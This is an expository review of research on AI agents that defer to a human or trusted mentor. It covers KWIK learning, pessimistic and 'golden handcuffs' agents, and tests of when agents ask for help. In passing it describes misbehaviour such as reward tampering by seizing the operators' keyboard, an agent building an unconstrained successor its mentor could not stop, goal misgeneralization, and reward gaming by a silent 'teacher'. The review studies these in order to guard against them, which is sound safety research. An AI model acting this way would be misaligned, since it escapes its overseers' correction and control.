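KWIK limits the number of questions, but a developer may care more about coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener study a system that learns from a random sample and then faces new cases from the same source. It answers when all the hypotheses that fit the data agree and declines otherwise. They prove that if one of the hypotheses is true, the system never makes a mistake. They also prove that no other system with this guarantee can have higher coverage, because when two hypotheses that fit the data disagree about a case, either could be true, so any answer might be wrong.

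For a finite set of hypotheses, doubling the number of examples halves the guaranteed limit on the share of cases a cautious learner refuses. But this limit also grows with the number of hypotheses, while the limit on the error rate of an ordinary learner that always answers grows only with the logarithm of that number. The natural logarithm of 1,024 is about 7, so with 1,024 hypotheses, ignoring constants, the cautious learner needs about 150 times as many examples to guarantee 99% coverage as the ordinary learner needs to guarantee 99% accuracy.

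With infinitely many hypotheses, there may be no guaranteed coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that even if every hypothesis is a flat boundary between positive and negative cases, an unlucky distribution of cases can force an error-free system to refuse everything. But if the cases come from a mixture of bell curves, the system has guaranteed coverage that improves as it sees more examples.

A system can also easily check whether flat boundaries disagree about a new case. It adds the case to its training examples as a positive and checks whether a flat boundary can still separate the positives from the negatives, then repeats the check with the case as a negative. If a flat boundary works both times, the system declines to answer. It never has to list the hypotheses, which would be impossible because there are infinitely many.

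More complicated hypotheses may have no such shortcut. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that efficient KWIK methods were known only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as a small number of rules or weighted sums of a few features. They listed extending the approach to neural networks as future research.

Like the earlier results on shrinking the refused region, El-Yaniv and Wiener's guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the examples. *Reliable prediction*, a 2016 wiki entry, argues that most learning theory is too weak when the data can change and a single mistake can be catastrophic. KWIK learning handles such changes, because when the hypotheses agree, their answer is guaranteed to be right wherever the case comes from. But both methods need one of the hypotheses to be true.

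### When no hypothesis is true

This requirement is the realizability assumption. When it doesn't hold, a deferring system can be wrong without giving any sign of its error. Li and colleagues require the limit on questions to hold even if the true rule is missing, but they don't require accurate answers in that case. A failing system therefore asks fewer questions over time, just as a successful one does.

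Suppose the user in the number example is thinking of all prime numbers. This rule fits the seven answers but is not one of the three in the table. If the system first asks about 9 and the user says no, only the rule "primes from 3 to 19" remains, so the system will reject 23 and every larger prime. If it first asks about 23 and the user says yes, only the rule "odd numbers" remains, so it will accept 9 and also the 954-digit number from the earlier example. In both cases the system has one rule left and never asks again, so the order of the cases determines whether it ends up too strict or too lax.

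A system can tell that the true rule is missing if a reply refutes every remaining rule. But a system with one rule left asks no questions, so it never gets such a reply. A person could check a random 1% of the answers on which the rules agree. If 5% of those answers were wrong, the check would find its first error after about 2,000 answers on average, when the system had already made about 100 mistakes. Such checks are a sensible precaution against ordinary errors, but they come too late if the first mistake is a disaster.

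In the number example, nobody had thought of the missing rule. The training data can also lead every hypothesis to depend on the same wrong feature, in which case a system with a hundred hypotheses is no safer than a system with one. Taylor and colleagues' tank classifier comes from a parable in which all the Soviet tanks in the training photographs stood in sunshine and all the American ones under clouds, so the system learned to recognize the weather. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tanks and another about brightness would defer on an American tank photographed on a sunny day. If all its hypotheses were about brightness, it would confidently label the tank Soviet.

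Weighted sums have a similar blind spot. Neither bleach nor ammonia releases toxic gas on its own, so every rule that adds up the effects of individual ingredients predicts that the mixture will be harmless. Because the rules agree, the system doesn't ask. A designer who foresees this can add an effect for each pair of ingredients, but with 500 ingredients, this raises the maximum number of questions from 500 to 125,250. Adding effects for every set of three raises it to nearly 21 million. Each addition lets the system catch more interactions but makes it less useful, because it may have to ask more questions.

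Combining several small families of hypotheses requires far fewer questions than allowing every possible hypothesis. Li and colleagues describe a learner that runs one KWIK method for each family and asks whenever a method is unsure or two of them disagree. Without noise, the maximum number of questions is the sum of the separate methods' limits, plus the number of families minus one. If a chemist knows of 40 pairs of ingredients that might react, a designer could add an effect for each pair and raise the limit only from 500 to 540 questions. This handles the reactions that chemists already suspect, but the system would still make mistakes when it met a new kind of reaction.

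Errors shared by all of a system's hypotheses become far more dangerous when the system searches for the best option. Suppose the hypotheses all greatly overrate the same one design in every 10,000. Someone who picks a design at random has a 0.01% chance of picking an overrated one. A system that searches 100,000 designs for the highest score will find about ten overrated ones and will probably choose one of them. It won't ask for help, because its hypotheses agree.

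Searching harder does no damage if the true rule is among the hypotheses, because they can't all be wrong about the same design. If the true rule is missing, they can all be wrong, and a powerful search is especially dangerous because it is more likely to find the designs where they are. The realizability assumption, that the true rule is among the hypotheses, is therefore most important for the systems that developers would most like to use for research.

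In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) allow for the possibility that every hypothesis is slightly wrong. They find that learning can then be substantially slower, even for simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, this method may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of features, even when the hypotheses are only weighted sums. If the number doubled with every feature, 30 features would take about a billion labels, compared with 30 labels when a weighted sum fits exactly and there is no noise.

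A weaker goal is to do as well as the best available hypothesis. Wiener and El-Yaniv show that a system that may abstain can match the best hypothesis in its set whenever it answers, even if none is perfect. The exact method is computationally hard, so they use an approximation. The best hypothesis also may not be very good. For example, if the user means all primes, the best of the three rules in the table is the primes from 3 to 19, which is wrong about 18 of the numbers from 1 to 100.

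### Extending a concept or staying cautious

New science can make even a good set of hypotheses out of date. Before relativity, a physicist could have listed many rules about mass, all of which assumed Newton's laws. Stuart Armstrong, who helped develop the race model in the previous section, calls the general problem "model splintering", in which the concepts that a system's goals depend on break down as its picture of the world changes. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he argues that this problem is close to the center of AI alignment. A more capable system has a better model of the world, but if its goals keep their old definitions, the results could be terrible.

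Armstrong's remedy, concept extrapolation, extends the old concept sensibly to the new situation. Sometimes this is easy. A car in a new color is obviously still a car, and physicists found a clear successor to the old concept of energy after relativity. Other concepts have several successors. "Temperature" could now refer to a quantity in physics or to how hot a person feels, and the two don't always match.

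In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI gets a reward for images labeled "happy". In training, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has "sad", so the AI doesn't need to distinguish the face from the word. Then it learns to change the text and can produce unsmiling faces marked "happy". At that point, Armstrong wants the AI to recognize that smiles and the word "happy" no longer always appear together, and to generate both possible versions of its goal.

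This could help with choosing hypotheses, which is the main difficulty for deferral. In another example, the AI learns to classify images that show either two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but each curve of each digit would work as well, so hundreds of rules fit. Armstrong suggests looking at new, unlabeled images. If many show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between the upper and lower digits. If the left and right halves of a digit vary separately, the AI should consider different rules. It can then ignore most of the hundreds of rules, because they never disagree about the images it encounters.

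The method relies on unlabeled data that includes cases where the relevant features do not occur together. That is reasonable for photographs, which are plentiful, but there are no pictures of a reactor that a system has just invented. A search could also produce the first case where two features that had always occurred together do not, as when the AI learned to write "happy" on an unsmiling face.

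A stronger argument for extrapolation is that caution alone can't produce a good answer if the people the AI consults don't have one. Armstrong's example is the statement that all men are created equal. Its authors did not intend to give women the vote, but later generations drew that conclusion from it fairly directly. An AI that asked them in 1776 whether women should vote would probably have received the wrong answer and acted on it. Armstrong thinks people will want an AI to extend ideas such as human flourishing to futures so strange that no existing training data covers them.

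It is easy to call an extension of a moral idea successful two centuries later, but an AI that extended the idea of flourishing by itself would have to act before anyone could tell whether it was right. Armstrong admits that no theory shows extrapolation must work or must fail. It does fail in some of Armstrong's simplified models, because there are too many ways to extend the concept and the wrong choice does too much damage. Armstrong regards the question as mainly experimental. Until experiments show that a method works for a given kind of concept, a system that asks first is safer for actions that people can't undo.

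The two approaches can also work together, and Armstrong mentions human feedback as one option. Suppose a system looks for treatments for a disease, and in its training data the patients whose blood tests improved were also the ones who got better. It then designs a drug that would improve the test results but leave the patients just as ill. A system that has split its goal into "better test results" and "healthier patients" can detect that the two disagree about this drug and ask a doctor which one matters. With two candidate goals, one question is enough, and asking it sacrifices little usefulness compared with refusing every new drug.

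The doctor's reply still won't help if both candidate goals leave out something important. A drug might improve the test results and make patients feel healthier for a year, then damage their livers. If neither goal covers what happens after the first year, the drug satisfies both and the system doesn't ask the doctor. Extrapolation can add hypotheses that a designer would have missed, but it can't guarantee that the right one is among them.

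## Guarantees for agents that hand control to a mentor

An agent that works for months takes millions of actions. Each action changes the situations the agent meets next, and some may do irreversible damage. Several researchers have worked out what such an agent can guarantee if it may hand control to a mentor, meaning a person or trusted policy (a rule for choosing actions) that chooses an action when the agent asks. Their theorems are also relevant to whether an agent this careful can ever do better than its mentor, which matters a lot for new science.

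### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why an agent can't learn safely alone. One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and by then it can't switch.

No strategy can guarantee a small loss. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps and earns 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell. If it picks the first action with probability p, it loses about 1,000 × (1 − p) on average when the first action is the good one, and about 1,000 × p when it is the bad one. Whatever p is, at least one of those losses is 500 or more.

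Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives nearly the same example and uses the term "traps" for states like Hell. Most theorems about learning agents either assume that there are no traps or exclude a trap's lasting damage once the next attempt begins. Kosoy points out that methods that exclude this damage eventually enter every trap they encounter, which is unacceptable for flying a spaceship or operating on a patient.

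An agent that may abstain can do a little better. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies one that has no mentor and learns only where it can guarantee that an error would not be catastrophic, which in practice means on inputs not too far from familiar ones. The agent stays cautious about the rest, so it has much the same problem as full conservatism.

Theorems about mentors usually measure an agent's success by regret, the reward it loses compared with a reference policy. An agent with zero regret relative to its mentor is as good as the mentor, while one with low regret relative to the best possible policy may be far better than its mentor. As a useful agent keeps working, its regret per step and the share of steps on which it asks its mentor should both keep falling.

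### Planning for the worst plausible world

The adjustable pessimist that michaelcohen described in the post discussed earlier comes from a paper by the AI researchers Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter. Their agent considers a large set of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that any actions would produce. It gives each model a probability and updates it as evidence comes in. To choose an action, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β. It then scores every policy by the lowest reward it would earn in any of those models, and follows the policy with the highest score.

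Suppose the agent gives one model a probability of 90%, another 8%, and others the remaining 2%. An untried method would earn 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, while the usual method would earn 0.6 in both. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first model and tries the new method. With β = 0.95, it considers both models, scores the new method at 0.1, and sticks with the usual one.

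An agent like this has little reason to explore, so the mentor does the exploring. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. The agent asks the mentor to act if this exceeds its own worst-case score by more than a random margin, or if its best worst-case score is zero.

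Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the agent's models, that the mentor's policy is among its guesses, and that real rewards always stay above some small positive number. They don't assume that situations repeat or that the agent can recover from mistakes. They prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking falls to zero, but they can't say how quickly. An agent whose probability of asking at step t was 1/√t would satisfy the theorem, yet it would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and the total would keep growing forever.

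The safety proof relies on an alternative model of the world. For any event that has never happened, this model matches the true world until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever. The agent's observations so far fit both equally well, so they can't make the alternative less likely relative to the true world. If β is high enough, the alternative is always among the models the agent considers. Any action that causes the event then has a worst-case score of zero, so the agent picks a different action. If every action scores zero, it asks the mentor.

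The proof covers every event that a program could detect within set limits on time and memory, including disasters that nobody has thought of. This is a big advantage over deferral with a short list of hypotheses, where a missing hypothesis about bleach and ammonia could lead to an accident. But good events have twins too, so the agent can end up avoiding new events that would be helpful, just as the system in the number example could not accept any new number once it considered the bare list of four.

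The probability that the agent ever causes the event without the mentor is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's initial probability. If that initial probability is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% takes a β of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter note that having the mentor choose the actions for a long initial period could make the true world much more probable before the agent takes over. The twin's probability would rise by the same factor.

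### Can a pessimist beat its mentor?

In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent, however pessimistic it is, will choose heads more than half the time in the long run and so will earn more than the mentor. Heads is already familiar, so the agent can earn more just by choosing it more often.

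The same example exposes a gap in the safety guarantee. Suppose an outside observer watches the choices and gradually becomes 99% sure that the coin is biased. This would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but it must eventually happen when the agent takes part. Yet a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost certainly not cause an unprecedented event like this itself. Both results can hold only if the mentor usually makes the choice that brings the observer to 99%. The agent favors heads until the observer is nearly convinced, and then the mentor takes a turn and happens to get heads. If the event were a disaster, an innocent action by the mentor could complete it in the same way.

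For more complicated worlds, Cohen and Hutter offer only an informal argument. An agent with no pessimism is close to optimal by definition, and people are not, so a moderately pessimistic agent should still do somewhat better than a human mentor. They suggest predicting how much better a 99% pessimistic agent would do by asking how often people fail to exploit patterns that their observations make 99% likely to be real, and they hesitantly answer "very often".

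This is plausible. A laboratory's records might show that a certain solvent improves yields, even if none of the chemists has noticed. But 99% pessimism is much too low for the safety theorem. If the twin's initial probability is one in a million, the theorem's limit on the risk is 0.01 divided by 0.000001, or 10,000. A probability cannot exceed 1, so that limit guarantees nothing. The informal argument for the agent's usefulness and the theorem about its safety need very different levels of pessimism.

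The gap is smaller where evidence is easy to gather. Suppose the solvent either always improves the yield or does so half the time by luck, and the agent initially considers the two equally likely. Seven successes in a row make it 99% sure that the solvent works, and 27 make it 99.999999% sure. A very pessimistic agent could therefore exploit patterns in experiments it can repeat. It would gain little from patterns in rare events, and no number of repetitions removes the twin of an event that has never happened.

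Cohen and Hutter also argue, informally and without regarding the question as settled, that pessimism would discourage an agent from tampering with its own reward. The agent might be unsure whether its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or on the number they type into a keyboard. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that takes both possibilities seriously would expect the worse result, with unhappy operators and a low reward.

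### Golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe a simpler agent that doesn't search for the worst case. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes a reward of −L is possible, for some large L. Otherwise it maximizes its expected reward, averaging over all its models. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose.

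At each step, the agent predicts its average future reward, using a discount factor γ to give earlier rewards more weight. With γ = 0.99, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%, so the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead. If the prediction is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action. When L is 100, a 2% chance of receiving −100 forever is enough to trigger a handover, even if the agent would otherwise receive the maximum reward of 1 at every step, because 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02. When L is a million, a chance of two in a million is enough.

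Mentors also take over at random times so the agent can learn from them. They only need to know a safe action in each situation, which is much easier than recognizing every dangerous action the agent might consider.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's performance approaches or exceeds that of its best mentor, leaving aside any mentors it almost never consults. The number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than that mentor, out of the first T, grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). Reducing the share of such steps tenfold therefore takes roughly 1,000 times as many steps.

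The expected number of handovers for safety is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where w is the probability that the agent initially assigns to the true world. With L = 100, γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million), the limit is about 139,000 steps. At one step per second, that is about a day and a half of a mentor's time over the agent's whole life, however long that is.

The random handovers take up much more of the mentors' time. In Ebtekar and Cohen's schedule, a mentor takes over at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and stays for ln(t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, the probability of a handover at the millionth step is 1% and the mentor stays for about 230 steps, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. At the trillionth step, they are still in control about 4% of the time. Ebtekar and Cohen chose the schedule to make the proof work, and a practical agent might need far less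 help.

### What the handcuffs rule out

If L is at least 2^(K + C), the agent never triggers an event before a mentor does. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognize the event, and C is a fixed constant. Each extra bit in K therefore doubles the minimum L, which also doubles the limit on safety handovers because that limit is proportional to L.

In the example above, L = 100 covers only events for which K + C is at most 6 bits, which is very little. At 20 bits, L must be about a million, and the limit on handovers rises from 139,000 steps to about 1.5 billion, or 46 years at one step per second. At 100 bits, about the size of 12 characters of ordinary text, L must be about 10³⁰. These are upper limits, so the agent might ask much less often, but nobody could rely on that in advance.

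A disaster with a long description might still cause a handover if something simple to describe happened for the first time at the same moment. For example, a reactor accident could take a long program to define, but it might coincide with the first temperature reading above 1,000 degrees, which a short program could recognize.

Unfortunately, a short program can also recognize many good results. Suppose a laboratory wants a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature, and its instruments report directly to the agent. Comparing a resistance reading with zero and a temperature reading with 20 degrees takes very little code. If L is large enough to cover that event, the agent's predicted reward drops to −1 or lower as soon as it happens, so the agent has a reason to avoid the result the laboratory wants.

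Ebtekar and Cohen concede that their agent doesn't distinguish between good and bad novelty, so some harmless actions are unavailable to it. The safety guarantee can also prevent the agent from achieving results that require more ability than the mentors have. They suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if someone can formally verify that those mentors are safe, but that requires solving the safety problem for the mentors first.

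The restriction is still looser than full conservatism. A new molecule among billions of similar ones usually has no short description that singles it out, so the agent could make it. The restriction mainly rules out firsts that are easy to describe, such as a record temperature, but these include many of the most valuable discoveries.

Mentors can also relax the restriction by example. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, the agent can't cause any of the event's first 36 occurrences, but the guarantee no longer stops it from causing the 37th. A mentor who had safely carried out a new procedure 36 times could then leave it to the agent. This would help turn a discovery into routine practice, but wouldn't help anyone make the discovery.

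Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantees improve on Cohen and Hutter's by including rates and a tighter safety limit. But no computer can run the agent exactly, because it considers every computable world. Restricting it to events that a program can check quickly would make it computable but still very slow. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took over from the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

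### Asking whenever a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues' agent does not need beliefs about every possible world. It starts with no knowledge of its environment and learns only from what the mentor does, without ever using the rewards. The main assumption is that an action safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. More precisely, if the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, the added chance of a catastrophe is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two situations.

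For example, a 3-millimeter spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same risk of cancer as a 3.1-millimeter spot. If the risk jumped between those two sizes, the measure of distance would have to place the two spots far apart, just as it had to give great weight to a trace of toxin in a burrito.

At each step, an ordinary learning method proposes an action. The agent then looks through the unfamiliar situations where it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If one of them is close enough to the present situation, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor says. It also asks at random on some steps so that the learning method keeps improving. The agent is almost fully conservative, except that it asks for help where a fully conservative system would refuse.

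The proof has three steps, which Plaut and colleagues call reductions because each one reduces a harder problem to an easier one:

1. They start with a method that learns the right answer after every prediction, and show that it still works if it gets the answer only at random times. With answers on a tenth of the steps, the limit on its errors is about ten times as high.
2. They add the check for similar situations. The method can still make errors, but only close to cases that the mentor has handled, so each error adds little risk. For longer runs, the agent uses a stricter definition of "close", and the total added risk over the whole run approaches zero.
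3. They show that any agent with such a guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The guarantee holds for every kind of catastrophe that fits the assumptions, including ending up in worse situations than the mentor would have reached. The loss of reward is at most T + 1 times the added risk.

If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, regret and queries both grow roughly as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). The two sources of added risk are the learning method's errors, about T^(1/(2n + 2)), and the distance limit, T^(−2/(2n + 2)). Their product, about T^(−1/(2n + 2)), is the total risk, and multiplying it by T gives the regret.

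Average regret per step therefore falls as T^(−1/(2n + 2)), which is extremely slow when n is large:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Increase in steps for a tenfold fall in the limit on average regret | Share of the first million steps spent asking, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 3% |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 10% |
| 10 | 10²² | 53% |

An agent that made a million decisions per second would need about 300 million years to make 10²² of them. The mentor's examples have to cover the whole space of situations. Ten segments of length 0.1 cover a line of length 1, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes ten billion cubes with sides of length 0.1. Plaut and colleagues describe their limits as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, meaning that the limits grow almost as fast as the number of steps. The researchers expect that an initial set of examples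 from the mentor could help a lot.

Better descriptions would also help. For the earlier experiments whose 500 features fell into ten blocks, ten numbers might be enough, but that would still leave the agent in the last row of the table. The agent also needs to measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and no such detector exists.

Even if all this worked, the theorem would guarantee only that the agent nearly matches its mentor. The agent ignores rewards, so it cannot learn that another action would be better. Such an agent would still be valuable, because thousands of copies could do an expert chemist's work at the same time. But any discoveries would have to come from doing more of the work the chemist could already do.

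### Better results from safe choices

Kosoy's agent can do much better than its mentor. It has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the mentor behaves. The agent periodically picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor has some chance of taking that action in the present state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent treats the action as safe and takes it. Otherwise, it lets the mentor act.

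This approach applies ambiguity-based deferral to safety. The agent can act while uncertain which action is best, as long as the action it takes is safe under every hypothesis it considers. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, so that very unlikely dangers don't keep it asking the mentor forever.

Kosoy assumes that the mentor never enters a trap and that in every state it takes the best action with a probability above some number ε. A mentor can meet these conditions and still do poorly on average. Suppose one of ten safe actions earns 1 and the others earn nothing. A mentor that chooses among them at random earns 0.1 on average, while the agent can learn to earn nearly 1.

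The advantage is even larger for long plans. If the mentor has a one in ten chance of choosing the right action at each of ten steps, it will complete the best plan once in ten billion attempts on average. The agent could learn to complete it every time, getting new results from familiar steps. This approach also deals with the problem of bleach and ammonia. A flask that contains bleach is a different state from an empty one, so seeing the mentor pour ammonia into an empty flask doesn't show that it's safe to pour ammonia into the flask with bleach.

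Ignoring constant factors, the agent hands over at most about ln(N)/(ηε) times, where N is the number of hypotheses. It starts with ln(N) units of uncertainty, and each handover removes at least roughly ηε on average. But the agent also drops unlikely hypotheses, and the probability that it drops the true one is at most η(N − 1). With 10 hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 2,300 handovers and the risk is at most 9%. With 1,024 hypotheses, keeping the risk to about 10% requires an η of 0.0001, which raises the limit to about 690,000 handovers.

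For a fixed list, the agent improves far more quickly than one that relies on similarity. Its average regret is measured against the best possible policy, and lowering the limit on that regret tenfold takes a horizon 10,000 times longer and about ten times as many handovers. The agent improves faster because it has a finite number of states and a short list of hypotheses that includes the truth. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent with finitely many states can eventually ask about all of them, whereas in the real world the same state never occurs twice.

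For new science, the more serious difficulty is the assumption that the mentor sometimes takes the best action in each state. If no chemist would ever try the crucial reaction, ε is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. A mentor that tried every safe action at random would satisfy the assumption, but someone would first have to know which actions are safe.

### Doing only what the mentor might do

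Developers already use a rough version of staying close to a mentor. When they train a language model to earn rewards, they often penalize it for departing from a base model that imitates human writing. The penalty, called the KL divergence, depends on how unlikely the new behavior is under the base model. If the trained model always does something that the base model would do one time in 1,000, the penalty is ln(1,000), or about 6.9. The penalty is infinite if the trained model does something that the base model would never do.

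*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that keeping a reward-maximizing system close to a base model can fail badly when that model only imitates people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't be sure what people would do, so it gives some probability to things they would never do, and more to simple behaviors than to complicated ones. The system can then switch to a simple, harmful policy with a small initial penalty and almost no penalty for continuing. More training data hardly helps, because something simple and new can always happen.

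Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an older language model. They trained a model to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. With a total penalty budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teacher better in 89% of transcript comparisons. Even a budget of 10 allows behavior that the base model would produce once in about 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent that often.

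Their solution replaces the imitator with a pessimistic one, which considers several plausible models of the mentor and gives each action the lowest probability any of them gives it. Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives them 50%, 20% and 30%. The pessimistic imitator uses 50%, 20% and 0%. These add up to 70%, and the imitator asks for help the other 30% of the time. Since the third action has a probability of zero, an agent with any finite budget can never take it.

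If the true model of the mentor is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor would. Staying close to the imitator is therefore at least as strict as staying close to the mentor. Cohen and colleagues also cite a proof that the sum, over all steps, of the cube of the imitator's probability of asking the mentor is finite. That probability can therefore exceed 1% on only a finite number of steps, although the total number of times it asks can still grow forever.

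The agent can do better than the mentor by choosing the mentor's better ideas more often. Suppose the quality of a chemist's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A budget of 6.9 for the agent's whole life lets it choose one idea from the chemist's best 1 in 1,000, which would score above 80. It could instead make about ten choices, each of which the chemist would make half the time. A larger budget allows more good choices but still doesn't permit anything the chemist would never do.

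Cohen and colleagues say the likely result is "decently-superhuman performance" and admit that they have no plan for reaching the highest levels. They also don't know how to build a practical version. They think several different models of the mentor might serve as an approximation, but are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. The missing-hypothesis problem therefore also applies to models of the mentor's behavior.

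### How far beyond the mentor?

A cautious agent can therefore do better than its mentor, but mostly by choosing more reliably among actions that the mentor might take. Over many steps, this could produce results that no mentor would reach. It would not help when every mentor would avoid the crucial step. The agents with the broadest protection against unknown disasters also avoid many harmless new actions. The table compares the five agents, using the symbols defined above.

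| Agent | When it asks | Main assumptions | Limit on asking | Can it exceed its mentor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter: worst-case planner | The mentor may do better, or every action has a worst-case score of zero | The true world and the mentor's policy are among its models | Probability falls to zero at an unknown rate | Yes in the coin example; otherwise only an informal argument |
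| Ebtekar and Cohen: Golden Handcuffs | Predicted reward is −1 or lower, and at random times | The world is computable and the mentors are safe | L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w) for safety, plus about T^(2/3) × ln(T) for learning | Possibly, but not through firsts that are simple to describe |
| Plaut and colleagues: similarity check | No similar case supports the action, and at random times | The mentor's actions carry over to similar situations | About T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)) | The guarantee is only to nearly match it |
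| Kosoy: delegation | Some remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take the action | Finitely many states, actions and hypotheses; the mentor is safe and sometimes takes the best action | About ln(N)/(ηε) | Yes, up to the best possible policy |
| Cohen and colleagues: pessimistic imitation | Plausible models of the mentor disagree | The true model of the mentor is among those considered | The cubes of the probabilities have a finite sum | Yes, within a budget for departing from the mentor |

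## Tests of asking for help, and who can answer

The theorems about mentors assume that an agent can tell when to ask and that the mentor knows what to do. Researchers have tested how well agents choose when to ask, using three kinds of trigger that are easy to confuse:

- A novelty trigger makes the agent ask when its input looks unlike the training data. This is full conservatism with asking in place of refusing.
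- An uncertainty trigger makes it ask when it is unsure which action to take.
- A disagreement trigger makes it ask when hypotheses that fit the training data give different answers. Only this one is ambiguity-based deferral.

### A coin in the wrong place

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on 1,000 randomly generated levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent had learned to run right, and it would jump over a coin in the middle of a level and keep going. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

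The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, which chose an action whenever the first agent asked. Trinh and colleagues tried five uncertainty triggers, such as asking when the probability of the agent's most likely action fell below a threshold. All five did better than never asking, by about the same amount. But the agent mostly asked once it had reached the right-hand wall, where the coin used to be. It rarely asked as it mistakenly passed the coin, because it was confident at that point.

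They also tried two novelty triggers based on Deep SVDD, a method that learns a compact region around the training data and measures how far each new input lies from the region's center. One trigger used the picture on the screen and barely beat the uncertainty triggers, because a coin takes up few pixels and moving it hardly changes the picture. The other used the agent's internal features, the numbers its neural network computes from the picture, and did better.

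None of the seven triggers beat asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step. The novelty triggers did about as well, and the uncertainty triggers did much worse. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because they came throughout the level, so the mentor could steer the agent before it went wrong. If the coin is on the screen for 30 steps, an agent that asks 10% of the time has a 96% chance of asking at least once in that time. Random asking works when advice at any of several moments is enough. If a plan has a single dangerous step, the same agent has only a 10% chance of asking at that step.

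Trinh and colleagues tested whether a better trigger was possible by training two comparison policies directly on the test levels, which a real developer usually couldn't do. These policies only decided whether the agent or the mentor would act at each step. The first, which could see the screen, asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and 0% of the time when it was absent. The screen therefore contained enough information to time the requests well, and the agent didn't need to ask often.

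The second comparison policy received only the agent's internal features as input. It asked for help 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Both policies did far better than any of the triggers, though the second showed no sign of detecting where the coin was.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. Running right had always worked in training, so the agent didn't need to track the coin. If the features are the same wherever the coin is, a novelty trigger that uses them can't detect that the coin has moved. They did not test a disagreement trigger, but one built on the same features would fail too, because those features can't express the hypothesis "reach the coin" for the trigger to compare with "run right". This agent was small and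 learned only one game, so a large model trained on varied data might well track the coin.

### Nineteen environments

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, ran a much larger test called YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control". It has 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. They compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask, and trained and tested more than 2,600 policies. The agent masters its training tasks alone and has access to the mentor only in the test, where the tasks are different.

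Each request for help subtracts a penalty from the agent's score. If the mentor earns 10 points in 100 steps, it averages 0.1 points per step. With the penalty set at half that average, 20 requests subtract one point. Danesh and colleagues vary the penalty from zero to the full average. At the full average, an agent that leaves everything to the mentor scores about zero.

No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Uncertainty triggers significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, the reverse of the earlier CoinRun result. Developers therefore can't rely on either kind of trigger without testing it on their own task. YRC-Bench did not include a disagreement trigger.

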